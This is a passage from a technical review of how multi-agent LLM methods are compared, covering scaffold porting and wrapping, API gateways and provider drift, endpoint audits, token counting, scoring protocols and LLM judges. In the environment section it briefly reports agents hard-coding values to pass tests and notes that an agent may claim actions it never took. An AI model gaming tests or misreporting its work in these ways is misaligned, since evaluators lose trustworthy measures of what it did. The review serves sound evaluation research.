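Some of MASLab's code has no original to compare with, because several methods came only in versions for particular benchmarks and Ye and colleagues wrote the general versions. One of these methods is MAV, which uses additional model calls to verify candidate answers. With Qwen-2.5-72B, MAV scored 82.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, almost the same as a single call. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, it scored 20.4%, while a single call scored 63.2%. MAV may really be that bad at GSM-Hard, or the general version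 may have a fault. This run probably used the general version, in which case comparing it with the official code could not show which explanation is right.

A port that passes with one model can still fail with another. AgentVerse, a method that recruits a team of agents for each task, requires the model to list the team in a strict format. When Ye and colleagues ran it on Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 57% of its failures on MATH. To find out whether the port is stricter about format than the original, a tester would have to run both on that small model.

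Testers could make the check more precise by recording the model's replies during a run of the official code and feeding the same replies to the port. Both programs should then send identical prompts at every step, at any temperature, and the first difference would point to the line that changed. The recordings would have to include ties, badly formatted replies and timeouts, or the check would miss these rare cases again.

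### What wrapping changes

Wrapped programs usually need some changes. Kapoor and colleagues had to edit scaffolds that supported only certain models, and others that failed without reporting an error. Emde and colleagues kept each framework's system prompts and error handling but had to convert the step limits, because one framework counts a tool call and its result as one step and another counts them as two. The same limit of 20 steps could therefore allow twice as many tool calls in the first framework.

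Wrapping also preserves the original program's mistakes. For τ-bench's airline tasks, Kapoor and colleagues ran the official few-shot agent, which gives the model some worked examples before each task. After they had spent $1,000, an automated search of the logs revealed that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself, so they threw out all of that agent's results. An adapter check would have passed, because the agent ran exactly as written.

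Some wrappers sit between the program and the model, where they can change the method. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute, redirects an outside agent's requests to the model under test. According to its *Agent Bridge* documentation, Inspect drops the agent's own temperature setting and token limits by default, because the agent's developers probably chose them for a different model. When the method is debate, this removes a setting that the previous section classed as native.

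Self-consistency could be affected more. A program can get the independent answers it needs by asking for, say, five replies in one request, but Inspect's default drops that number too. The provider would then normally send back one reply, leaving the method with only one answer to vote on. Testers can tell Inspect to forward these settings, but they first have to notice that the method depends on them.

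Agents that use more than one model raise a similar problem. Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model, and Inspect's bridge for sandboxed agents sends these to the model under test unless the tester maps the smaller model's name. The bridge logs a warning when it substitutes a model, so a tester who reads the logs can notice the change.

In AgentCompass, Chen, Ding and colleagues ran PinchBench, a set of productivity tasks, with an agent called OpenClaw. They used a later version of OpenClaw for Kimi K2.6 than for the other models, because the earlier version mishandled replies that contained reasoning but no final text, which Kimi sometimes produced. The fix was sensible, but it means that Kimi's score reflects a different scaffold from the rest.

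Testers can also check a wrapped agent against published scores, but any gap is hard to interpret. *AgentCompass* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official result on SWE-bench Pro with OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. Where two official figures existed, the comparison used the closer one, so it tends to understate the gaps. The paper suggests different scaffold versions and benchmark-specific adaptations as possible causes, but a faulty adapter would produce the same kind of gap.

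A harness that wraps methods may still port benchmarks, and those ports also need checking. MultiAgentBench tests groups of agents on tasks such as research and bargaining. In MASEval's *MultiAgentBench* documentation, the developers warn that they have not yet validated their version against the original implementation, and they advise caution in comparing its results with the original paper's. Emde and colleagues used this benchmark in their experiments. Their comparisons between frameworks can still be fair if the port treats every framework alike, but the scores may not match those from other software.

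The same documentation describes a case where the two-function adapter is not enough. MultiAgentBench can score how well agents communicate, but MASEval computes this score automatically only for agents in one adapter. Any other adapter has to supply a log of who told what to whom. Emde and colleagues describe their interface as a minimum and expect some frameworks to need more.

### One trip through three frameworks

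Even a faithful adapter can hide large differences in how methods work. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) traced one small job through three designs as part of MAFBench, their suite for comparing agent frameworks. The job was to plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York on a $500 budget. Every design had a planner and specialists for flights, hotels and the budget, and used the same web search, calculator and model (GPT-4o-mini).

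| Design | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 4 | 138 | 45 | 35 |
| CrewAI | 7 | 2,677 | 463 | 382 |
| Minimal environment-based design | 4 | 296 | 204 | 74 |

In LangGraph, the developer defines the workflow as a graph. Each of the four agents runs once and passes its result along a fixed edge. The search and the calculation are separate steps in the graph, so ordinary code runs them and the model's prompt doesn't need to include tool descriptions.

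In CrewAI, the planner delegates to the specialists at runtime, and the tools belong to the specialists. Each specialist calls the model once to request a tool and again to read the result. With one call for the planner and two for each of the three specialists, the total is seven model calls.

CrewAI used about 19 times as many input tokens as LangGraph, mostly because each call carried about 11 times as much input, while the number of calls was only 1.75 times as high. Tool descriptions, role texts and tool results presumably account for much of the difference in input per call. An exact breakdown is not available because Orogat and colleagues could not retrieve the prompts that CrewAI generates internally when it delegates. They recorded the task descriptions and total token counts instead.

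In the third design, the agents act on a shared record of the trip instead of addressing each other. Each agent receives the current state of that record as part of its input, which is why the design used about twice as many input tokens as LangGraph for the same number of calls. Orogat and colleagues wrote this minimal version themselves and used ordinary code to update the record. Concordia, an established framework of the same type, has a model interpret every action, which adds calls. The figure of four calls therefore applies only to this implementation, not to environment-based designs in general.

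LangGraph's low count also depends on how Orogat and colleagues wrote the task. LangGraph lets developers attach tools to agents, as CrewAI does. When Orogat and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o-mini never used the tool and produced no valid plan if the instruction presented it as optional, but the run succeeded when the instruction described the tool as the way to get prices. Anyone porting a method from CrewAI to LangGraph would face the same choice, and could cut the method's token use many times over without changing its roles, tools or task.

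All three versions would look alike behind HAL's `run` function, since each takes a request and returns a plan. The token counts are comparable because Orogat and colleagues sent every request through a single client that counted them. But the trace has no score for plan quality. LangGraph's replies averaged 11 tokens and CrewAI's 66, so the plan that used the fewest tokens may also have been the least detailed.

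### Choosing between the two

Porting suits research on what makes a method work. The shared base class enforces common limits, and a reader can find the whole procedure in one function and remove parts of it to test their effect. But every method has to be rewritten. The rewritten version goes out of date when the original changes, and the comparison may favour whichever methods the porters understand best. Ye and colleagues reduced that risk for EvoMAC by getting the official implementation from its developers and leaving the method unchanged.

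Wrapping suits finished systems, and for a closed commercial agent it may be the only option. It tests the program people use, including parts that someone porting it might have dropped as unimportant. But testers have less control. A token limit may be set deep in the original code, and a single `run` function has no separate place for a phase like AFlow's optimisation. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their minimal interface takes more initial work than a more prescriptive library, and they have tested it with at most five agents.

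Their paper criticises HAL as limited to single agents and tied to Weave for logging. The first criticism is too strong, because HAL's `run` function can contain any number of agents, and the paper's own comparison table rates HAL's multi-agent support as partial. However, HAL's interface has no standard way for a method to return each agent's history separately. The criticism about Weave is consistent with the HAL paper of October 2025, in which Kapoor and colleagues report that one bug in Weave took months to fix. Later versions of HAL may offer other loggers.

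Inspect now supports cooperating agents, although Emde and colleagues write that its design has no notion of them, which makes it hard to trace each agent separately. Inspect's *Multi Agent* documentation describes three ways to combine agents: a supervisor can hand a conversation over to another agent, a program can call agents in a set order, or one agent can use another as a tool. Tracing has also improved. In March 2026, the Inspect adapter for Claude Code began to mark which agent each event belongs to, according to release notes from Meridian Labs (2026).

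The page for version 0.5.1 of MASEval, *LLM-based Multi-Agent Evaluation & Benchmark Framework*, still lists Inspect's multi-agent support as partial and gives MASEval full marks in all eight columns. A similar table in the HAL paper gives HAL full marks in all five. "Partial" is still defensible for outside programs, though. Labelling Claude Code's agents took work specific to Claude Code, and someone who connects their own debate script to Inspect may still have to record which of the three debaters made each of the six calls.

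## One route to the model: endpoints, parameters and token counts

The debate has to send six requests to a model whether the testers port it or wrap it. All six can pass through one piece of software, called a gateway. The gateway may be a library on the tester's own machine, like LiteLLM, which Kapoor and colleagues use in HAL, or a commercial service like OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several providers that host the model.

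### One call, there and back

Take one debater's second-round call. The debate code hands the gateway a message history and some settings, in a format that OpenAI introduced and many other providers imitate:

```json
{
  "model": "provider/model-name",
  "messages": [ ... ],
  "temperature": 1.0,
  "max_tokens": 2048,
  "reasoning_effort": "high",
  "tools": [ ... ]
}
```

The gateway finds the provider for the named model and rewrites the settings in the form that provider expects. The provider's serving software then uses the model's chat template to turn the messages into a single text, which the model continues. If the agent has tools, the software also adds their descriptions to the text, and afterwards converts any tool calls in the output into structured records. The gateway returns the reply in a common format, with the text, any tool calls, the reason the model stopped, and the number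 of input and output tokens.

The debate code therefore uses the same interface for every model, and changing the model takes one line. The gateway standardises only the format of the request, though, and providers can still process it differently.

### Settings that change on the way

Reasoning effort settings are hard to compare across providers. Kapoor and colleagues report that LiteLLM maps "high" to 4,096 reasoning tokens, about a sixteenth of the smaller budget in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs, while OpenAI does not disclose what its own "high" means. Two models run at "high" may therefore have had very different token budgets. LiteLLM also checked whether a model could use the setting by matching its name against a pattern for OpenAI's o-series, so the setting did not work for GPT-5 until someone updated the library.

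Providers also remove settings. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an argument that tells the model to stop generating text at a given string. Scaffolds that relied on it broke, and developers had to change them before testing the new models. Any comparison with older models then involved two versions of the scaffold.

Some endpoints accept a setting but ignore it, without returning an error to alert the tester. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked 36 OpenRouter endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They sent each endpoint 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and compared the first 16 tokens of the replies. Six endpoints appeared to ignore the temperature. A tester who ran debate at several temperatures on one of these endpoints would conclude that temperature makes no difference.

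Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode on its own API, so MASLab's default of 0.5 would not be available there. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from April 2026, attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings.

Tool calls depend heavily on the serving software. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same tool request to four common serving programs and got four kinds of behaviour:

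- Ollama refused the request for two models, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, because of a flag in their templates.
- llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned a reply.
- vLLM, with its default settings, refused the request for both models they tried.
- SGLang accepted it but returned any tool call as ordinary text.

The scaffold in this experiment stored Ollama's refusals as ordinary replies without a tool call. An analyst who didn't know this would have scored Phi-3 and Gemma-3 at 0%, although neither model had run. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, every reply from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 contained a valid call, but the model then stopped responding.

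Describing tools in the prompt for every model would be uniform but not neutral. Given the same written instructions, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 82% valid calls when the request also included the structured tool list and 44% when it did not. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 89% with the list and 91% without it. These figures are rough, with only eight episodes per model, but Llama's drop is large enough to suggest that a common tool format, like a common scaffold, can favour some models.

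### One name, several models

Even a correctly translated request may reach a different model from the one the tester intended. On the day DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, the provider Together AI began serving it under the old endpoint name. A tester who ran self-consistency through that endpoint the day before and debate the day after could have attributed the new model's improvement to debate.

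Kapoor and colleagues also found that OpenRouter, in its default settings, could send one call to a provider running the model in FP4 and the next to one running it in FP8. These quantised copies store each of the model's weights in about 4 or 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but may reduce accuracy. Three supposedly identical agents in a debate could therefore be answering from different copies. Of the 36 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classified, eight served 4-bit weights, and two added the provider's own system prompt.

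Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, whose company runs an API-routing service, propose treating a hosted model as a service with eight attributes:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model version, p the provider, π the request format and its quirks, W the context limit, C the prices, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. A paper that names only the model specifies at most v.

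The context limit matters for debate because each agent's history grows as it reads the others' answers. A gateway that silently drops the oldest text could remove the problem the agents are debating. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a 25-turn conversation that introduced facts early and asked for them at the end. GPT-4o recalled them in all five attempts through OpenAI's own API, but in only two of five through one commercial gateway. The test cannot show whether the gateway cut the history or used a weaker model.

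Lin and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions. The classifier identified 97% of GPT-5's responses as GPT-5 when they came through the official API. The share ranged from 13% to 97% across nine commercial gateways. The lowest shares make it likely that another model was substituted for GPT-5. The middling ones are harder to interpret, because an added system prompt or altered setting could also stop the classifier from recognising a genuine GPT-5.

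### How far providers of one model differ

The most detailed public comparison concerns Moonshot's own open-weight model. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each provider and compared the responses with those from its official API. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the tool's specification. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's model calls tools on the same requests as the official one:

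trigger similarity = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (provider's tool calls + official tool calls)

A selection of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Model | Served by | Requests with tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905 | Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | vLLM, self-hosted | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
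| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1,958 | reference | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | at least 73% | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.1% |

Even on the official API, repeated runs of K2 0905 averaged 84% trigger similarity, which is why Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. Nebius failed by making too few calls and Chutes by making too many. If the reference runs contained the numbers of calls in the table, the formula implies that Nebius's deployment made only about 485 of the 1,274 official calls, while Chutes's deployment made nearly all of the 1,958 official calls plus about 1,745 others.

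These gaps do not prove that anyone served inferior weights. Moonshot's official API converts the identifiers of earlier tool calls to K2's expected format before passing them to the model, and a provider that skips this step gives the model a slightly different prompt. Moonshot also advises providers to constrain the output to fit the tool's specification. Five other companies reached 100% schema accuracy on K2 0905, so the problem was evidently fixable, and some of the low scorers may have fixed it since. Moonshot sells access to the API it uses as the reference, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

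The differences extend beyond tools. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the results of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition varied surprisingly between hosts, even with 32 runs per host.

A weak provider puts the method that makes more calls at a disadvantage, even when both methods use the same provider. At Together's 84.6% schema accuracy for K2 Thinking, a method that needs one tool call gets a valid one about 85% of the time. A method that needs six gets six valid calls only 37% of the time (0.846⁶), assuming that errors are independent and the scaffold does not retry. With a provider at 99.9%, the second method would lose almost nothing. The choice of provider could therefore change which method scores higher.

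### Testing which model is behind an endpoint

For open-weight models, a tester can compare an endpoint's replies with what the claimed model would be likely to write. But honest providers use different temperatures, penalties and default prompts, which also change the text. The *API-TAIL* test tries to distinguish these differences in settings from the substitution of another model.

The tester runs the claimed model locally and has it score each reply, token by token. If *s* is how surprising a token is to the model (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* the surprise the model would expect at that point and σ² the variance of that surprise, the score of a reply at temperature *T* is

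z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

A typical reply scores near zero. The tester then picks the temperature at which the batch's scores balance out around zero. This removes most of the differences due to legitimate configurations, which tend to shift all the scores together. Replies from another model should still stand out individually, so the tester counts those that score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the tester runs the same procedure on local copies of the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For Qwen3.8-27B with long replies, the threshold was five such replies out of 200.

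On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues assumed were serving the advertised model, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that swapped in another model for a tenth of requests, using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in API charges. It did worst when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. For one deployment of that model with long replies, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

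Harness builders worry most about swaps between these closely related models. Together's change from R1 to R1-0528 was a swap between releases, but it affected every request, while the experiments tested substitution rates only up to 25%. The test also passed 4-bit endpoints on short replies. On long replies, it flagged 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits and never flagged 4-bit Qwen endpoints.

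Earlier tests have similar problems. *Model equality testing* compares a sample of API replies with a sample from the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it usually missed quantised copies of smaller models, and that a change of serving software could produce a false result. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection by ranking each API reply among locally generated ones. But when Mei and colleagues adapted both tests to allow for legitimate variation, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. Passing an audit is therefore decent evidence against a crude substitution but weak evidence against a subtle one. All three tests require the model's weights, so they don't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

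### Pinning, self-hosting and checking the request

The simplest protection against drift is a dated snapshot, a model name that specifies the release. "DeepSeek R1 0528" is safer than "DeepSeek R1", if the provider offers it and always uses that name for the same release. The date identifies only the weights, so the provider can still change the precision, the serving software or a default prompt. Once the provider retires the snapshot, nobody can repeat the run. Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the set-up behind the endpoint changes, and a harness should store it with every reply.

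Testers who use OpenRouter can pin a provider by listing it as the only one allowed to answer. This stops requests from switching between providers but leaves any variation within each one. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models label sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, 100 times per sentence, with the temperature at 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers, so pinning would have removed less than half of it.

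Higton and colleagues got perfectly reproducible labels at temperature 0 on their own hardware. Self-hosting an open-weight model, for instance with vLLM, also prevents anyone from replacing the weights unnoticed. But results that are repeatable on one setup may still differ on another. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six serving programs with the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.5% on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama.

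Two hidden defaults explain much of that gap. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised repeated words, which hurts arithmetic, where the same numbers recur. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Testers can correct such defaults once they know about them. The remaining differences come from rounding and from the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute similar differences to the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors.

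Despite these differences, the five models in this experiment kept the order they had with the reference software in 19 of 20 combinations of serving program and benchmark. In the other combination, two models with close scores swapped places. Competing methods often have scores just as close, so all methods should run on the same serving program and version.

Self-hosting a model can also introduce the same faults as using a poor provider. In Moonshot's table, self-hosted vLLM did little better than Together on K2 0905. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging these tool calls, advises using copies of K2 that include particular updates to the chat template. Someone who downloaded the model before those updates would have the right weights but a faulty template. Moonshot's newer set of checks would help find such faults, but running all of them takes about 15 hours on two servers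 with eight GPUs each.

A value in a configuration file may never reach the provider, but a harness can check the request it actually sends to any endpoint, as Contrast does. Zhang and colleagues passed the calls of all six scaffolds in their EvoX comparison through a shared "Model Bridge", which translates between API formats and enforces the agreed model, reasoning setting and output limit. Checking the temperature of outgoing requests in the same way would reveal that Inspect drops an agent's own setting by default.

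Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that request checks cannot guarantee what happens on the provider's side. A request with a temperature of 1.0 would pass the audit at all six endpoints that ignored the temperature. Detecting such endpoints requires a test of behaviour, such as the 20-prompt comparison. The evaluation harness EvalScope includes a behavioural test. According to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the test replays Moonshot's prompts against any endpoint and compares the tool calls with the official ones. Running it before and after an experiment would show whether the endpoint's tool calling had changed in between.

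Testers can't be completely sure what they are calling when they use a closed model. They can still protect the comparison by running debate and self-consistency on each problem at about the same time, so that a change at the provider affects both methods. If they ran one method this week and the other next week, such a change could look like a difference between the methods.

### Tokens are not a common unit

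The usage record returned with each reply counts tokens, and these counts are not directly comparable between models with different tokenisers. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and each family of models has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into these pieces. Suppose a 1,500-word solution comes to 1,950 tokens with one tokeniser and 2,300 with another. MASLab's limit of 2,048 tokens would leave the first intact and cut off the end of the second, probably including the answer. A token limit is therefore equal for two methods on the same model, but not for two models with different tokenisers.

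Token counts for the same model can also differ between providers. Lin and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o through the official API and ten commercial gateways. The reported input ranged from 137,475 to 142,318 tokens, a spread of 3.5%, although the tokeniser should have been the same. Some gateways may have added text to the prompts, counted tokens differently or used another model. The reported output ranged from about 197,000 to 365,000 tokens.

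Cached tokens need a column of their own. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its previous work and charge less for that part. Lin and colleagues calculate the expected charge as

cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

The official API reported 67,705 of its 139,025 input tokens as cached, while seven of the ten gateways reported none. HAL calculated SWE-agent's costs without the discount for cached tokens. This overstates costs most for methods that keep resending a long history, as many multi-agent methods do.

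Testers can save the text of every call and recount its tokens with one reference tokeniser, which gives a fair measure of how much text each method read and wrote. They still need the provider's own token counts, because many reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the provider charges for but does not return. A recount of a debate's six visible answers could miss most of what the model generated.

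## Shared tasks, environments and scoring rules

A fair comparison of agent methods also depends on four things outside the method: the text of the task, the tools, the starting state of the environment, and the rule that turns the outcome into a score. The scoring rule is the easiest to test, because a tester can score the same answers under different rules.

### Five ways to mark an answer

Ye and colleagues compared five scoring protocols in MASLab. They ran MASLab's methods on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with Llama-3.3-70B, and checked the protocols' verdicts by hand.

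Two of the protocols use a language model. In the two-step protocol, Llama-3.3-70B extracts the final answer from the method's output, then compares it with the reference answer in a second call. The other protocol uses xVerify, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to check answers, and needs only one call. The remaining three are fixed rules from earlier work. One comes from the code of DyLAN, a multi-agent method that adjusts its team during a task. Another follows the rule of Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MATH. The paper labels the third HF.

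| Protocol | Type | Agreement with the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Language model | 98.59% |
| xVerify | Language model | 98.35% |
| DyLAN's rule | Fixed rule | 65.65% |
| HF rule | Fixed rule | 41.65% |
| Hendrycks-style rule | Fixed rule | 27.29% |

The choice of protocol changed the methods' ranking. Switching from the two-step protocol to DyLAN's rule moved MAV from first to tenth and DyLAN from fifth to third. AgentVerse scored 79.0% under the two-step protocol and 25.6% under the Hendrycks-style rule.

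In MASLab's main results, the methods solved between 73% and 82% of the MATH problems. If the hand-checked answers were typical, a protocol that marked every answer correct would have agreed with the human checkers about three-quarters of the time, more often than any of the three rules did. The Hendrycks-style rule did little better than marking every answer wrong.

A rule-based checker has to find the final answer before comparing it with the reference answer. It may look for the LaTeX command that draws a box, or take the last number in the text. If a debate ends with a plain sentence giving the dice probability as 5/18, a checker that looks for a box finds nothing and marks the answer wrong. The comparison can also fail. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based checkers may reject because of a missing space, as in "f(x)=2x" against "f(x) = 2 x", or a missing plus sign before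 an infinity symbol. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that widely used rule-based checkers marked some correct responses wrong.

A scoring rule tends to favour the method it was written for. Developers write the rule while looking at their own method's output, and their prompts ask for the format the rule expects. Other methods' prompts may not ask for that format, so those methods can lose marks for correct answers. DyLAN's official program includes its own function for extracting mathematical answers, and Ye and colleagues had to change what the program returns before they could compare it fairly under other protocols. They also warn that adding format instructions can raise a method's score without making it any better at mathematics.

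Methods that optimise themselves can automatically adapt to the kinds of output a scoring rule marks highly. Ye and colleagues compared two such methods, AFlow and GPTSwarm, using AFlow's own rule for both the optimisation and the final test. AFlow did best, while GPTSwarm got worse after optimisation. They think AFlow's optimiser is probably more effective, which may be right, but AFlow also had the advantage of its own scoring rule. Rescoring both sets of outputs with xVerify would help to separate the two explanations.

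### When a model marks the answers

MASLab now uses xVerify by default. For programming tasks, it has a language model extract the code from a method's output and runs that code against test cases. This removes much of the dependence on format, but the agreement of over 98% with human checkers was measured on one benchmark with one model's answers. The protocols still disagreed with the checkers on at least 1.4% of those answers, which is larger than the 0.8-point gap between MAV and AgentVerse in the main results.

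Other model judges do much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on answer checking, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. If a method's true accuracy is *p*, the judge accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of correct ones, the measured score is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

When the same judge scores two methods with the same error rates, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). Here that factor is about 0.5, so true accuracies of 79% and 71% would appear as 73.3% and 69.2%. The ranking stays the same, but the lead shrinks by about half. If the judge is more lenient towards one method's style of answer, the ranking can also change.

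Judges can also be too strict. The same review describes a specialised judge, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which the response was only a single symbol or a stock phrase for opening a line of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. A multi-agent method that breaks down after its first sentence could therefore receive credit. The two-step protocol may reduce this risk because it extracts an answer first, but the harness should still mark empty or broken outputs as failures before they reach the judge.

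*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also lists judge biases towards longer answers, the first of two options and text from the judge's own model family. Where a benchmark needs a judge, UniACE uses Gemini-3-Flash, which is also one of the models it ranks. Zhu and colleagues checked this judge against human labels on 300 rollouts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.95 between the judge and the human labels, compared with 0.97 between the human annotators. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B reached 0.93 and 0.91.

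Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not depend on which of these judges they use. The agreement makes a large bias unlikely, but a pooled figure can't rule out a small preference for Gemini's own answers. A stronger test would score all the models with each judge and compare the rankings.

Replacing the judge can change scores even when the answers stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that graded essays and found that the severity of the marks changed in all five. The judge's agreement score rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by a larger amount when 4.6 replaced 4.5. The judges ran on a hosted platform, so changes in the serving software may have caused some of these shifts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successively larger Qwen3 judges and successive releases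 of MiniMax's models. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 series robustly improved on the previous judge.

Using several judgements does not necessarily improve scoring. Yang and colleagues found that sampling the same judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated. Debate between judges could change many decisions, but without logs of parsing errors and fallback rules, nobody could tell whether the discussion caused the changes. Debate therefore has the same problems when it is used for scoring as when it is the method being tested.

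A harness should fix and record the LLM judge's version and prompt. If the judge has to change, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first having the new judge score a frozen set of examples from the same domain. If all the scores shift by the same amount, the tester can correct for it. If the examples change order, no overall correction will restore the old ranking, so the tester has to score all the old outputs again with the new judge. A new judge that can't tell the examples apart is unsuitable.

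### The tools and the starting state

For many agent tasks, the final message is the wrong thing to score, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight without having done so. El Filali and Bedar recommend checking the environment instead, for example by reading a test mail server's log to see whether the agent sent an email.

UniACE scores τ-bench tasks by comparing the database the agent left with the one a correct agent should leave. It produces the correct version by replaying the benchmark's reference actions on a fresh copy of the airline's database. If a task also requires an answer, both the answer and the database must be right.

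This is more objective than marking a message, but it can still reject a useful result. El Filali and Bedar mention a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem through a loophole in the airline's policy but failed the test.

An agent can pass test cases for code without doing the work. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had hard-coded plausible values to pass the tests.

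Checking the final state makes sense only if every method starts from the same state. Suppose debate repairs a program and leaves the corrected file on the machine. If self-consistency then runs on the same machine, the tests may already pass before it starts. Leftovers can also lower a score, for instance when old files fill the disk. El Filali and Bedar recommend wiping and rebuilding the environment before every trial.

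UniACE gives each task its own copy of any files and databases. For a card game that runs on a small server, it shuts down the old server when a new task begins. HAL can run each task in a separate container or virtual machine. A harness should reset the environment between tasks but not between a method's agents, because whether three debating agents share a folder is part of how the debate works.

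A harness needs to control tools as carefully as it controls state. For GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, MASLab provides one toolkit with web browsing, search, code execution and readers for documents, images, audio and video. The toolkit stops waiting for a website after 30 seconds and ends a task after 10 web interactions. A slow website therefore delays every method by the same amount, but the cap on interactions most disadvantages methods that browse a lot.

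Some comparisons are uninformative even with a common toolkit. With GPT-4.1, debate scored 24.9% on GAIA, about 21 points below ReAct-MASLab, but debate had no web access or other tools, which probably explains most of the gap. Several of the tools also contain a language model, usually the same one that runs the agents, so switching from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 improves the image reader as well as the agent. This matters when testing how well a method works with each model.

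### Live web or frozen pages

Resetting a machine does not reset the internet, where pages change, websites block automated visitors, and search engines reorder their results. Zhu and colleagues compared the live web with UniACE's saved pages, or snapshots, on web questions from BFCL and research tasks from MultiAgentBench. In the research tasks, a team of agents reads related papers and proposes a new idea.

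| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Snapshots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 | +34.5 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 | +37.7 |

The snapshots raised every score, but by very different amounts. The gap between the two models shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5 on BFCL and grew from 4.3 to 35.0 on the research tasks. Both live scores on the research tasks are near the bottom of the scale, which starts at 20 because UniACE converts the judge's marks of 1 to 5 into percentages of the maximum.

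The transcripts show how the live web caused failures. One BFCL question asks for the current headmaster of the school that the president of the Philippines attended. With snapshots, the agent opened two pages from the school's website, one naming the current headmaster and one announcing his successor. On the live web, the school's server refused every request. The agent searched for the right name but could not confirm it before running out of steps.

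The model is not at fault for this kind of failure. The case for freezing is weaker where the frozen pages merely agree with the answer key. Another question, for example, depends on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The key is based on Rochester, New York, but the live search pointed to Endicott, so the agent looked up the wrong mayor according to the key. The frozen pages led to the expected answer by removing a disagreement about the facts.

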